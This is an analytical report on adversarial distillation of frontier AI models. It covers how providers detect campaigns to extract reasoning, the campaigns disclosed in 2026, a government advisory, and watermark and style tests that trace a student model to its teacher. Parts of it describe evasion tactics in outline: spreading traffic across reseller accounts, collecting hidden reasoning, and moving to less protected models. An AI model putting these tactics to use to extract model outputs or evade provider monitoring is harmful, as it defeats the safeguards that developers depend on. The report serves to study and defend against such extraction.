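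Safeguards still matter when a distiller wants a particular dangerous skill. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity work from Fable and gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. One model's safeguards therefore keep a skill from distillers only if every comparable model is similarly well protected, and open models that a distiller can run privately may have no lasting safeguards.

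Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's safety classifiers to the student. The student may learn to refuse some requests if the dataset contains refusals, but distillers usually discard refusals because those responses don't answer the question. A developer who wants a safe student has to add safeguards separately, and anyone who downloads the student's weights can run it without those safeguards.

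## How API providers detect distillation, and how well

An API provider has a copy of every question and answer, and the customer's payment record and IP address. This makes a distiller who uses an API much easier to investigate than one who runs a private teacher. But the provider has to identify the distiller among a huge number of ordinary customers, many of whom send similar requests, before the distiller has collected enough data.

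### What providers look for

Providers can seldom identify distillation from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts, but Anthropic treats them as a sign of distillation when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

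Providers therefore look at what large groups of requests have in common. A business mostly asks about its own customers, documents and software, whereas a distiller wants huge numbers of answers in the few areas most valuable for training, such as coding, tool use and reasoning. A distiller who needs hundreds of thousands of prompts will probably have software write them, so many will have the same structure with different details filled in. The provider's software can group requests by structure even if no two are identical.

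Requests for written-out reasoning are stronger evidence, because few ordinary customers need the model's exact reasoning in bulk. Anthropic says Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, so that Claude would write out its reasoning before the answer in a form that was easy to collect. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such requests.

The number of requests per account is a poor signal of distillation. Dividing the reported totals by the number of accounts and days gives at most 860 requests per account per day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 280 for part of Zhipu's and 13 for Xiaomi's. A programmer using a coding agent can easily send more than that. Distillers also often spread their traffic over many accounts, resellers and providers, and mix it with other people's, so each provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

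Providers can also use payments and timing to link accounts. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, supposedly separate accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times. Providers can also compare internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details that software sends with each prompt. Anthropic says it used this metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek.

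A distiller may use a new account at its limit from the first day, whereas a typical customer starts with a few experiments and sends more requests as its product grows. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for this immediate heavy use. They say the accused companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so they also recommend comparing each subscription's price with its usage. Providers already have a commercial reason to do this, since heavy use of a flat-rate subscription can cost them money.

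Some campaigns become obvious only when providers share information. Anthropic found that Zhipu was using Claude to grade answers from another American company's model, so Anthropic's records contained evidence of a campaign against a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic say they share technical indicators, such as suspicious addresses, with other AI companies.

### Why one flag is not enough

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if distillation is rare. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning and that the classifier catches 95% of those attempts. A million requests would then include 100 attempts, of which the classifier catches 95, and up to 1,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct would be

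95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

This may be acceptable for blocking a single answer, but it would be a poor basis for banning a customer.

Repeated flags are much more convincing than a single flag, but false flags on the same account aren't independent. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests should get about one false flag, and the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million if the errors were independent. But a tutoring company that needs worked solutions, or a laboratory that tests how well models reason, could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Payment and account records help here because a real tutoring company has a verifiable identity and no reason to operate through hundreds of unrelated-looking accounts.

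Identifying who is behind a campaign is a separate problem. Anthropic says the metadata for one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of another fitted MiniMax's published product plans. This evidence is plausible, but Anthropic has described it without publishing the underlying records. OpenAI has published less. It linked the core of a July campaign to people working on behalf of Moonshot but declined to give evidence "for security reasons", according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Outside analysts can be more confident in the number of requests, which providers have to count for billing, than in claims about who made them.

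### The campaigns disclosed so far

Anthropic has published by far the most figures, in February and September 2026. Google's threat-intelligence team reported a smaller case in February. Someone sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts to try to get it to reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. OpenAI's case comes from its 30 September post. The last column divides each total by the 800,000 answers in the standard job.

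| Provider and date of report | Accused company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Standard jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not given | not given | 0.2 |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | hundreds | not given | 4 |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | 13 million | not given | not given | 16 |
| Google, February | not named | 100,000 | not given | not given | 0.1 |
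| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | May to July | 189 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | May to July | 29 |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | not given | 14 days | 15 |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | 17 days | 4 |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 0.5 |
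| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, in part | 16,000 at the peak | 4,000 | 2 days | 0.02 |

Anthropic puts the three February campaigns at about 24,000 accounts in total.

Most of these campaigns were large enough to supply the standard job of 800,000 exchanges several times over. Alibaba's, at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would have done so once in about six and a half hours. DeepSeek's July traffic would have taken 22 hours and Zhipu's four days.

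However, an exchange is one request and one reply, and the reply may be much shorter than the 10,000-token answers in the standard job. The median request in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent benchmark produced 444 output tokens. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 67 billion output tokens, enough for about eight standard jobs instead of 189. For agent work, it makes more sense to count trajectories. If each trajectory took 50 turns, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 trajectories, more than the 200,000 in the agent job.

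Many exchanges didn't produce new traces. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and DeepSeek used some of its February traffic for grading. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal software for training models. The table is therefore a better guide to how much traffic a company can get through than to the size of its final dataset.

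The September campaigns total about 190 million exchanges, over eleven times as many as those in February. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase comes from more distillation and how much from better detection. The total is hard to divide among companies because they sometimes use the same resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Whether the providers noticed in time

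OpenAI seems to have caught the campaign against it fairly early, at least by volume. It first saw suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation. The 16,000 prompts are only 2% of the number in the standard job, and some of them presumably failed. Google says it recognised its case in real time and protected the model's reasoning.

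Stopping a campaign doesn't necessarily fix the vulnerability it exploited. Johnson reports that outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar vulnerability in August, after the campaign had ended. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerability and that other companies' models have the same one.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. But MiniMax had made 13 million exchanges, and detecting a campaign before the student's release is still late if the distiller has already saved the teacher's answers.

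Anthropic detected Alibaba's distillation too late to keep the data from being used, since banning accounts doesn't delete outputs already collected. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Anthropic says the collected reasoning went into training three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

By October, Anthropic was banning some accounts, though not necessarily all, within two hours of their first attack, according to 许. At the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts, each account would make about 70 exchanges in that time, so a distiller would need over 11,000 accounts to collect 800,000 answers. That would seriously hinder a small group, but Anthropic has seen a single reseller network run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Fast bans therefore make large campaigns more expensive but not impossible.

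Small datasets give a provider very little to detect unless the prompts openly ask for hidden reasoning. A set of 1,000 traces, like the ones that worked surprisingly well in early 2025, is about what a single Zhipu account sent in four days.

### What the newer defences achieve

The 90 to 99% reduction Anthropic reported in October means distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report. Besides the classifiers and the limits on editing conversations, Anthropic no longer lets older models read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can use Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning.

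A tenfold reduction would still leave a campaign as large as Alibaba's with plenty of data. If it applied evenly to all 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, or 19 standard jobs. A hundredfold reduction would leave 1.5 million, or about two standard jobs. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would fall to 1.2 million with a tenfold reduction and 121,000 with a hundredfold one, so how much data remains depends heavily on which end of Anthropic's range is closer to the truth.

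OpenAI tested its defences by having AI models attack them. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, six models took part. They adapted their approach to what they saw and had no more information than an outside customer would. That test gave the 0.2% success rate for reasoning from earlier prompts. For reasoning about the current prompt, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026).

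The 0.9% figure is more relevant to a distiller's costs, because a distiller can use whichever approach works better. At that rate, a full trace would cost about $44 instead of $200, and the standard job would cost about $36 million, which is still far more than running an open model.

The test compared an older model with its original defences to a newer model with updated ones, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. 日本時事新聞 also points out that OpenAI gave no figure for legitimate requests that its safeguards block by mistake. The result is hard to judge without that figure, because a provider can always reduce extraction by refusing more ordinary questions.

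OpenAI also looks for groups of related accounts and bans them together. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, treats these investigations as separate from the checks on individual requests. According to webindia123, OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The upper end is roughly equivalent to one network a week of the size Anthropic described. This number reflects OpenAI's effort, but it doesn't show what proportion of distillers OpenAI catches.

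Both companies can measure only the distillation they know about. Suppose a provider detects nine of ten equally large campaigns and cuts the data they collect by 99%. It would report a 99% reduction, but the true reduction would be 89%, because the tenth campaign continues as before. Some distillers may also have changed their methods or moved to another provider, as Zhipu did when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results. That would look like success in Anthropic's figures even if the distillers collected as much data elsewhere.

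The reductions also apply mainly to hidden reasoning, not to visible answers or a coding agent's commands.

Providers could test detection better by letting an outside team try to collect a dataset of known size, without telling the staff who look for distillation. The team could report how much it collected before the provider noticed, and repeat the test with datasets of different sizes. Neither company has published such a test.

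### Transcripts collected by somebody else

Buying old conversations avoids most of these defences, because the buyer never contacts the provider. The conversations SenseTime bought came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which saved the text and sold it.

Other companies reportedly collected conversations themselves. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to run a reselling service that offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's own. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. Over ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way, and most of its accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

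These conversations are hard to recognise as distillation because they are ordinary use when they take place. Real people write the questions, so the subjects vary widely and the wording follows no common template. The 300,000 requests came through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. The provider can still notice that the accounts belong to a reseller, but it can't tell from the requests alone whether the reseller keeps the text or who buys it later. The disclosed totals therefore leave out an unknown amount of data.

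Banning a reseller also cuts off its customers, some of whom may not know that it is breaking the provider's rules. Anthropic describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. OpenAI's rules, which took effect on 20 November, are more targeted. A service that connects other people directly to OpenAI's models needs prior approval, but a company that only builds the models into its own app does not. This should help with legitimate resellers, but fraudulent ones are unlikely to apply.

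Investigating a campaign can also reveal a lot of private information about people to the provider. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot campaign describes surveillance footage that one user had submitted and live passwords from another. Both users thought they were using Moonshot's model, but Moonshot had exposed their data by sending it to Claude.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. OpenAI had already told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models.

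The agencies' figures are vaguer than Anthropic's. Their "billions of tokens" could mean one good reasoning dataset or a hundred, since the standard job alone comes to 8 billion. The agencies also leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses, and include StepFun, which Anthropic does not.

Some details are hard to reconcile with public release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before one of the twelve, Claude 3.7, came out in February. Two others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but that wouldn't explain why the list includes models released after mid-2025.

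The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without an account. These problems are a good reason not to rely on the advisory to identify exactly which teacher trained which student, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's much more detailed evidence.

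The agencies recommend three measures. The first two, better detection and more sharing between companies, are largely things providers were already doing. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* calls the advice to detection teams a fairly conventional extension of existing methods. The third measure is more controversial: to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful to them.

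Secretly altering answers could seriously harm customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. A blocked customer knows it and can complain, but a customer who gets slightly worse answers may use them in a product or a medical study. The agencies also say that the accused companies test the quality of answers to detect this. Innocent customers are much less likely to run such tests, so the practice might harm them more than experienced distillers. Openly switching suspected requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, avoids most of this problem.

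### The dispute over the accusations

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and that the ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

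The companies themselves have said less. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but Johnson's article contains no reply. In material published with the 2025 Nature version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that its base model was trained on web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such answers in the last phase of pretraining. This statement doesn't cover the later stages of training, where distilled traces would be most useful, or the 2026 campaigns.

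Part of the disagreement is about words. American officials and companies speak of stealing and attacks. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is a normal method. Anthropic and the agencies agree, but object to distilling a model without its owner's permission. "Theft" is a misleading word for some of this distillation, because the company keeps its model and often gets paid for the answers. Breaking a provider's terms is usually a contract dispute. Using stolen credit cards and other people's API keys, as Anthropic says the resellers do, is fraud regardless of how the answers are used.

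The Chinese charge of a double standard also has some merit. American AI companies trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. This makes it harder for the companies to argue that copying text for training is wrong in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of stolen credit cards.

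People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. DeepSeek's report on V3 said that the figure covered only the final training run. Adding the price of the data would not have raised the figure much. At $15 per million output tokens, which Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8 billion tokens would cost $120,000, or about 2% of $5.6 million. The agencies' point is stronger if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop a comparable teacher itself.

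The volume of text suggests that distillation plays a more limited role than "core" implies. V3's pretraining data was about 1,850 times as large as the standard job. Distillation can't supply most of that, and it doesn't provide a model's architecture or the software that runs it efficiently. But a relatively small set of good traces can greatly improve a model's reasoning after pretraining, as DeepSeek's own student models show. So distillation has plausibly been central to how some Chinese companies improve their models after pretraining, but it is much less plausible that it explains most of their progress.

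Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the accusers, also have interests at stake because they compete with the accused companies and support tighter export controls on chips. In *Distillation AI Systems*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, an analyst named Qian argues that beliefs about China's AI rise are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as defences improve. If he and the agencies are right about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year as the new defences take effect. If the lag stays at four to ten months, either distillation mattered less than the agencies think or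 the defences work less well than the providers report. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only weeks after Anthropic described its new defences, so the model's scores are weak evidence either way.

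## What a finished student reveals about its teacher

Even if nobody notices a distiller collecting traces, an analyst may later be able to identify the teacher by examining the student. The analyst can look for a mark that the teacher's owner deliberately put in the text, or for unintended similarities between the student and the teacher.

### How a watermark gets into the text

A language model often has several good choices for the next token, and software normally uses a random number to pick one. To add a statistical watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the last few tokens. The text looks normal, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the tokens fit the results.

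Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a simple version of this. The software calculates a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token and picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the next word could be "overcast", with a probability of 0.6, or "grey", with a probability of 0.4. If R is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the values are

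0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41,

so the software writes "grey". R changes with the preceding words, so over many choices each token still appears as often as its probability implies. To detect the mark, the key holder adds up −ln(1 − R) for all the tokens in a text. Ordinary text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more.

Claude's watermark is related to this method. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced it in mid-August, to comply with EU law. The watermark is weak in code and factual passages, where often only one token is right. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with watermarks, even when customers use them through an API or a cloud company, though the watermark is less reliable on six older models. The campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and Moonshot ran from May to July, so their data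 probably has no watermark.

### How the mark passes to a student

If the teacher's text is watermarked, the tokens in it follow the watermark's key. Training on that text makes the student slightly more likely to choose the same tokens after the same words. Researchers call this effect radioactivity.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, developed a test for whether a student was trained on a teacher's watermarked text. At each position, their watermark uses a key and the two preceding tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and makes those tokens more likely. The tester feeds watermarked text from the teacher into the student and records the student's top prediction at each position. A student that never trained on such text should pick green tokens about 25% of the time. A higher share over 225,000 positions is evidence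 of distillation.

The strength of the evidence is measured by a p-value, the probability that a student not trained on watermarked text would give a result at least as extreme. When 5% of the student's training text was watermarked, the p-value was below 1 in 100,000. This version of the test requires the student's weights. With only API access, the tester has to score the student's own answers, and detection required at least 10% of the training text to be watermarked. If the provider had kept the exact exchanges used for training, 1% was enough for detection with either kind of access.

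The test can give false positives if the tester counts repeated phrases, because a student may copy green tokens from the prompt regardless of its training. When such tokens were counted, students tested through an API had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ even though they had not trained on the teacher's watermarked text, which would look like overwhelming proof that they had. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false positives. If the software does not apply the watermark token by token, a model that writes like the teacher will pick green tokens more often than chance, even if it never trained on the teacher's text.

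### Current error rates

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) give the best recent figures in *Watermark Basins*. They trained 1,200 students on watermarked mathematics traces, using only 1,900 traces for each student. The students came from 24 base models with 0.1 to 8.2 billion parameters.

Their detector needs only the student's answers, about a million tokens of them. It calculates how a small separate model's parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely. It does the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes the changes that mathematics answers have in common. It then ranks the 1,000 keys by how well they match the student. If the student was not trained on the teacher's output, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

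The table shows the share of distilled students that the detector caught. The older test is the API version of the 2024 method.

| False-positive rate | Watermark uses one preceding token | Watermark uses three | Older test, three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 80% | 20% |
| 1% | 86% | 65% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 45% | 1% |

Most of the students the detector missed had failed to learn much mathematics, so a useful student is easier to detect than these averages suggest. But with the three-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces were watermarked. To detect more than 90% of students, it needed 75% of the traces to be watermarked.

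The tester also has to guess what data the distiller collected. In one comparison, the detector caught 83% of the students when it used questions like those in their training data, but only 4% with coding questions and 1% with ordinary chat.

Further fine-tuning on clean data cut detection to between 1% and 4%, while reinforcement learning hardly affected it. A tester with the weights and the original traces could still detect at least 95% of the fine-tuned students, so the mark remained in their parameters. Developers often train a model further after distillation, so a negative result through an API is weak evidence that the model wasn't distilled from the teacher.

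A mark can reach a student that never sees the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) put a mark into the scores a teacher gives a student's answers, and the mark showed up in the form of the student's answers and in how it solved problems. Such a mark could help trace the use of Claude for grading, which Anthropic attributes to several companies.

### Tests without a watermark

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) compared suspect models with models they had trained themselves. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the suspects were 3-billion-parameter Llama models. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. The test identified every distilled suspect at a false-positive rate of 2%, the lowest rate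 that 50 comparison models can establish.

The same measurements were nearly useless on single examples. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a membership test as one that checks whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Chen and Du's single-example tests caught less than 10% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate. Each example provides only a little evidence, so the tester has to combine hundreds of them to get a convincing result.

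The perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The tester had questions from the suspect's training set and trained the comparison models in the same way as the suspect. The innocent models had learned from reference answers, not from another AI teacher. The study therefore doesn't show whether the test can tell a student of one Qwen model from a student of its close relative, which is often what an investigator would need to know.

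Writing style is easier to test because the test needs only text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models to identify who had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models from 11 laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its accuracy for the other eight was at most 35%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 often passed for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models often passed for GPT.

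Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. The result for Kimi K3 fits Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot, but the Qwen result fits less well, because Anthropic attributes by far the largest campaign against Claude to Alibaba. The style of a model's short stories may reveal little about where it learned to write code.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared word sequences were an unreliable way to identify a student's teacher, but that students did copy their teachers' patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so it can identify the real teacher only if that teacher is on the list.

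### Models that give another model's name

Some models answer "who are you?" with a competitor's name. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models did this, most often naming OpenAI. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that 36 of 102 models gave another model's name on at least one prompt.

One of the 36, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called itself "ChatGPT" in response to one Chinese prompt and "DeepSeek" in response to another. These answers are poor evidence that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, because they more likely come from Chinese training text in which AI assistants introduce themselves by those names.

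Kimi K3 attracted more attention because of the accusations against Moonshot. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that K3 gave its name as Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July. Three days later it did so in none of 10 runs, presumably because Moonshot had fixed the problem. A developer can remove the wrong name from the training data or train the model not to use it, so a correct answer also proves little.

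The post also describes tests by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When he wrote the beginning of K3's answer, K3 continued with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Claude models never use for themselves. K3 therefore probably learned these names from code, documentation or request records rather than from Claude's descriptions of itself.

K3's style gives mixed evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a characteristic opening, such as "I want to be direct with you", in 88% of its honest answers to a set of test questions. K3 used one in only 11%, even when told that it was Claude. However, K3's stories and articles usually pass for Claude's.

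### How a match can be indirect

A student can resemble a teacher that its developer never used. Web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, and DeepSeek has said that the pages it used to train its base model included answers from OpenAI's models. Anyone can download the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples, and a student trained on them would probably resemble QwQ-32B even if its developer had never run that model.

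Many teachers are also related to each other. For example, Chang and colleagues used DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student as the teacher in their experiments. That student is a Qwen model trained on R1's traces, so a model trained on its output might match it, Qwen and R1.

A watermark with a secret key largely rules out confusion between related models, because no other model's software has the key. But a student could still acquire the watermark from reused text. Stray Claude answers on the web would probably make up too small a share of the training data to trigger the detector from Chang and colleagues, but the 2024 test, which uses the student's weights, could detect them at a 5% share. Neither test could distinguish a student trained mostly on Claude traces that somebody else had published from one whose developer had paid Anthropic for them.

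### Why most matches can be false

Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 models, 20 of which are students of one watermarked teacher. The table applies the detection rates Chang and colleagues found for the three-token watermark.

| False-positive rate | Students caught, of 20 | Innocent models flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 13 | 10 | 57% |
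| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

At the 1% false-positive rate, for example, the share of flags that are correct is 13 ÷ (13 + 9.8) ≈ 57%. The strictest setting makes a flag believable but misses more than half of the students. Checking each model against several teachers increases the risk of a false match. With ten teachers and a 1% false-positive rate for each, a model trained on none of them has about a 10% chance of matching at least one.

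The test is much more useful when there is already a suspect. If other evidence makes it an even bet that a particular model is a student, a match at the 1% rate raises the probability to

0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.01) ≈ 98%.

An inspector should therefore use these tests to check a specific suspicion, and not to search through every model on the market.

### What each test needs

| Test | Access to the student | What else the tester needs |
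|---|---|---|
| Watermark, Sander and colleagues, 2024 | weights, or answers through an API | key and watermarked teacher text |
| Watermark, Chang and colleagues | answers through an API | key and control of the teacher's watermark |
| Comparison models, Chen and Du | token probabilities or token choices | the distiller's questions, the teacher, 100 trained models |
| Style, Desai and colleagues | one text | a strong AI model |
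| The model's own name | a short conversation | nothing |

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, propose another test that uses the student's weights and the teacher's API. They tried it only on image models, so their results provide little evidence about how well it works on text models.

The most reliable tests depend on the teacher's owner, who holds the watermark key and the query records. Anthropic offers its watermark detector to regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers, among others, but it checks pieces of text rather than models. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that an ordinary watermark detector fails on a student's answers because the inherited mark is too faint.

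A developer who keeps the student private avoids almost all of these tests, because outsiders can't download its weights or query it through an API. Text that leaves the company could still expose the student, but someone would first have to suspect it.

An inspector with legal powers would do better to ask for the training data than to test the student. In the 2024 study, about 100 tokens of the teacher's original text were enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of one in a million, whereas testing the student took hundreds of thousands of tokens. But the draft treaty's rule on handing over training data would not cover any of DeepSeek's students, because their training runs were too small.

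### What a match says about the route

If the student matches an open model such as R1, the developer may have run that model privately, paid a host to run it or downloaded somebody else's traces. R1's licence allows all three, so the match isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

Claude's watermark gives more evidence of how the developer got the text, because the software that generates the text adds the mark. A thief who runs stolen weights with ordinary software produces text without it. A student that carries the mark must have learned from text that came through Anthropic's service or one of its cloud partners. The mark doesn't identify the customer, so the developer could have bought access directly, used a reseller or acquired old transcripts. It also doesn't rule out that the developer has stolen weights as well.

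A company can also put a watermark into the model's weights. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained a few secretly chosen expert blocks to favour a secret list of tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the places where those experts are active and counts the favoured tokens that follow. Across eight models, the method detected 92.5% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and the models' accuracy fell by 0.4% on average. The method still detected 79% to 81% of texts written by students of the watermarked models.

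This watermark stays in the model's answers after the weights are stolen, but it would also be in every answer the company sold through its API if the API ran the same weights. A match would identify the teacher but not show whether the developer had bought the answers or stolen the model.

In principle, a company could use both watermarks. A student that carried the mark from the weights but not the one from the software would look like the product of stolen weights. But in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, further fine-tuning on clean data hid the software's mark from the text-only test in at least 96% of the students, so its absence is weak evidence of theft. An investigator would still need direct evidence, such as a record of the weights leaving the company.
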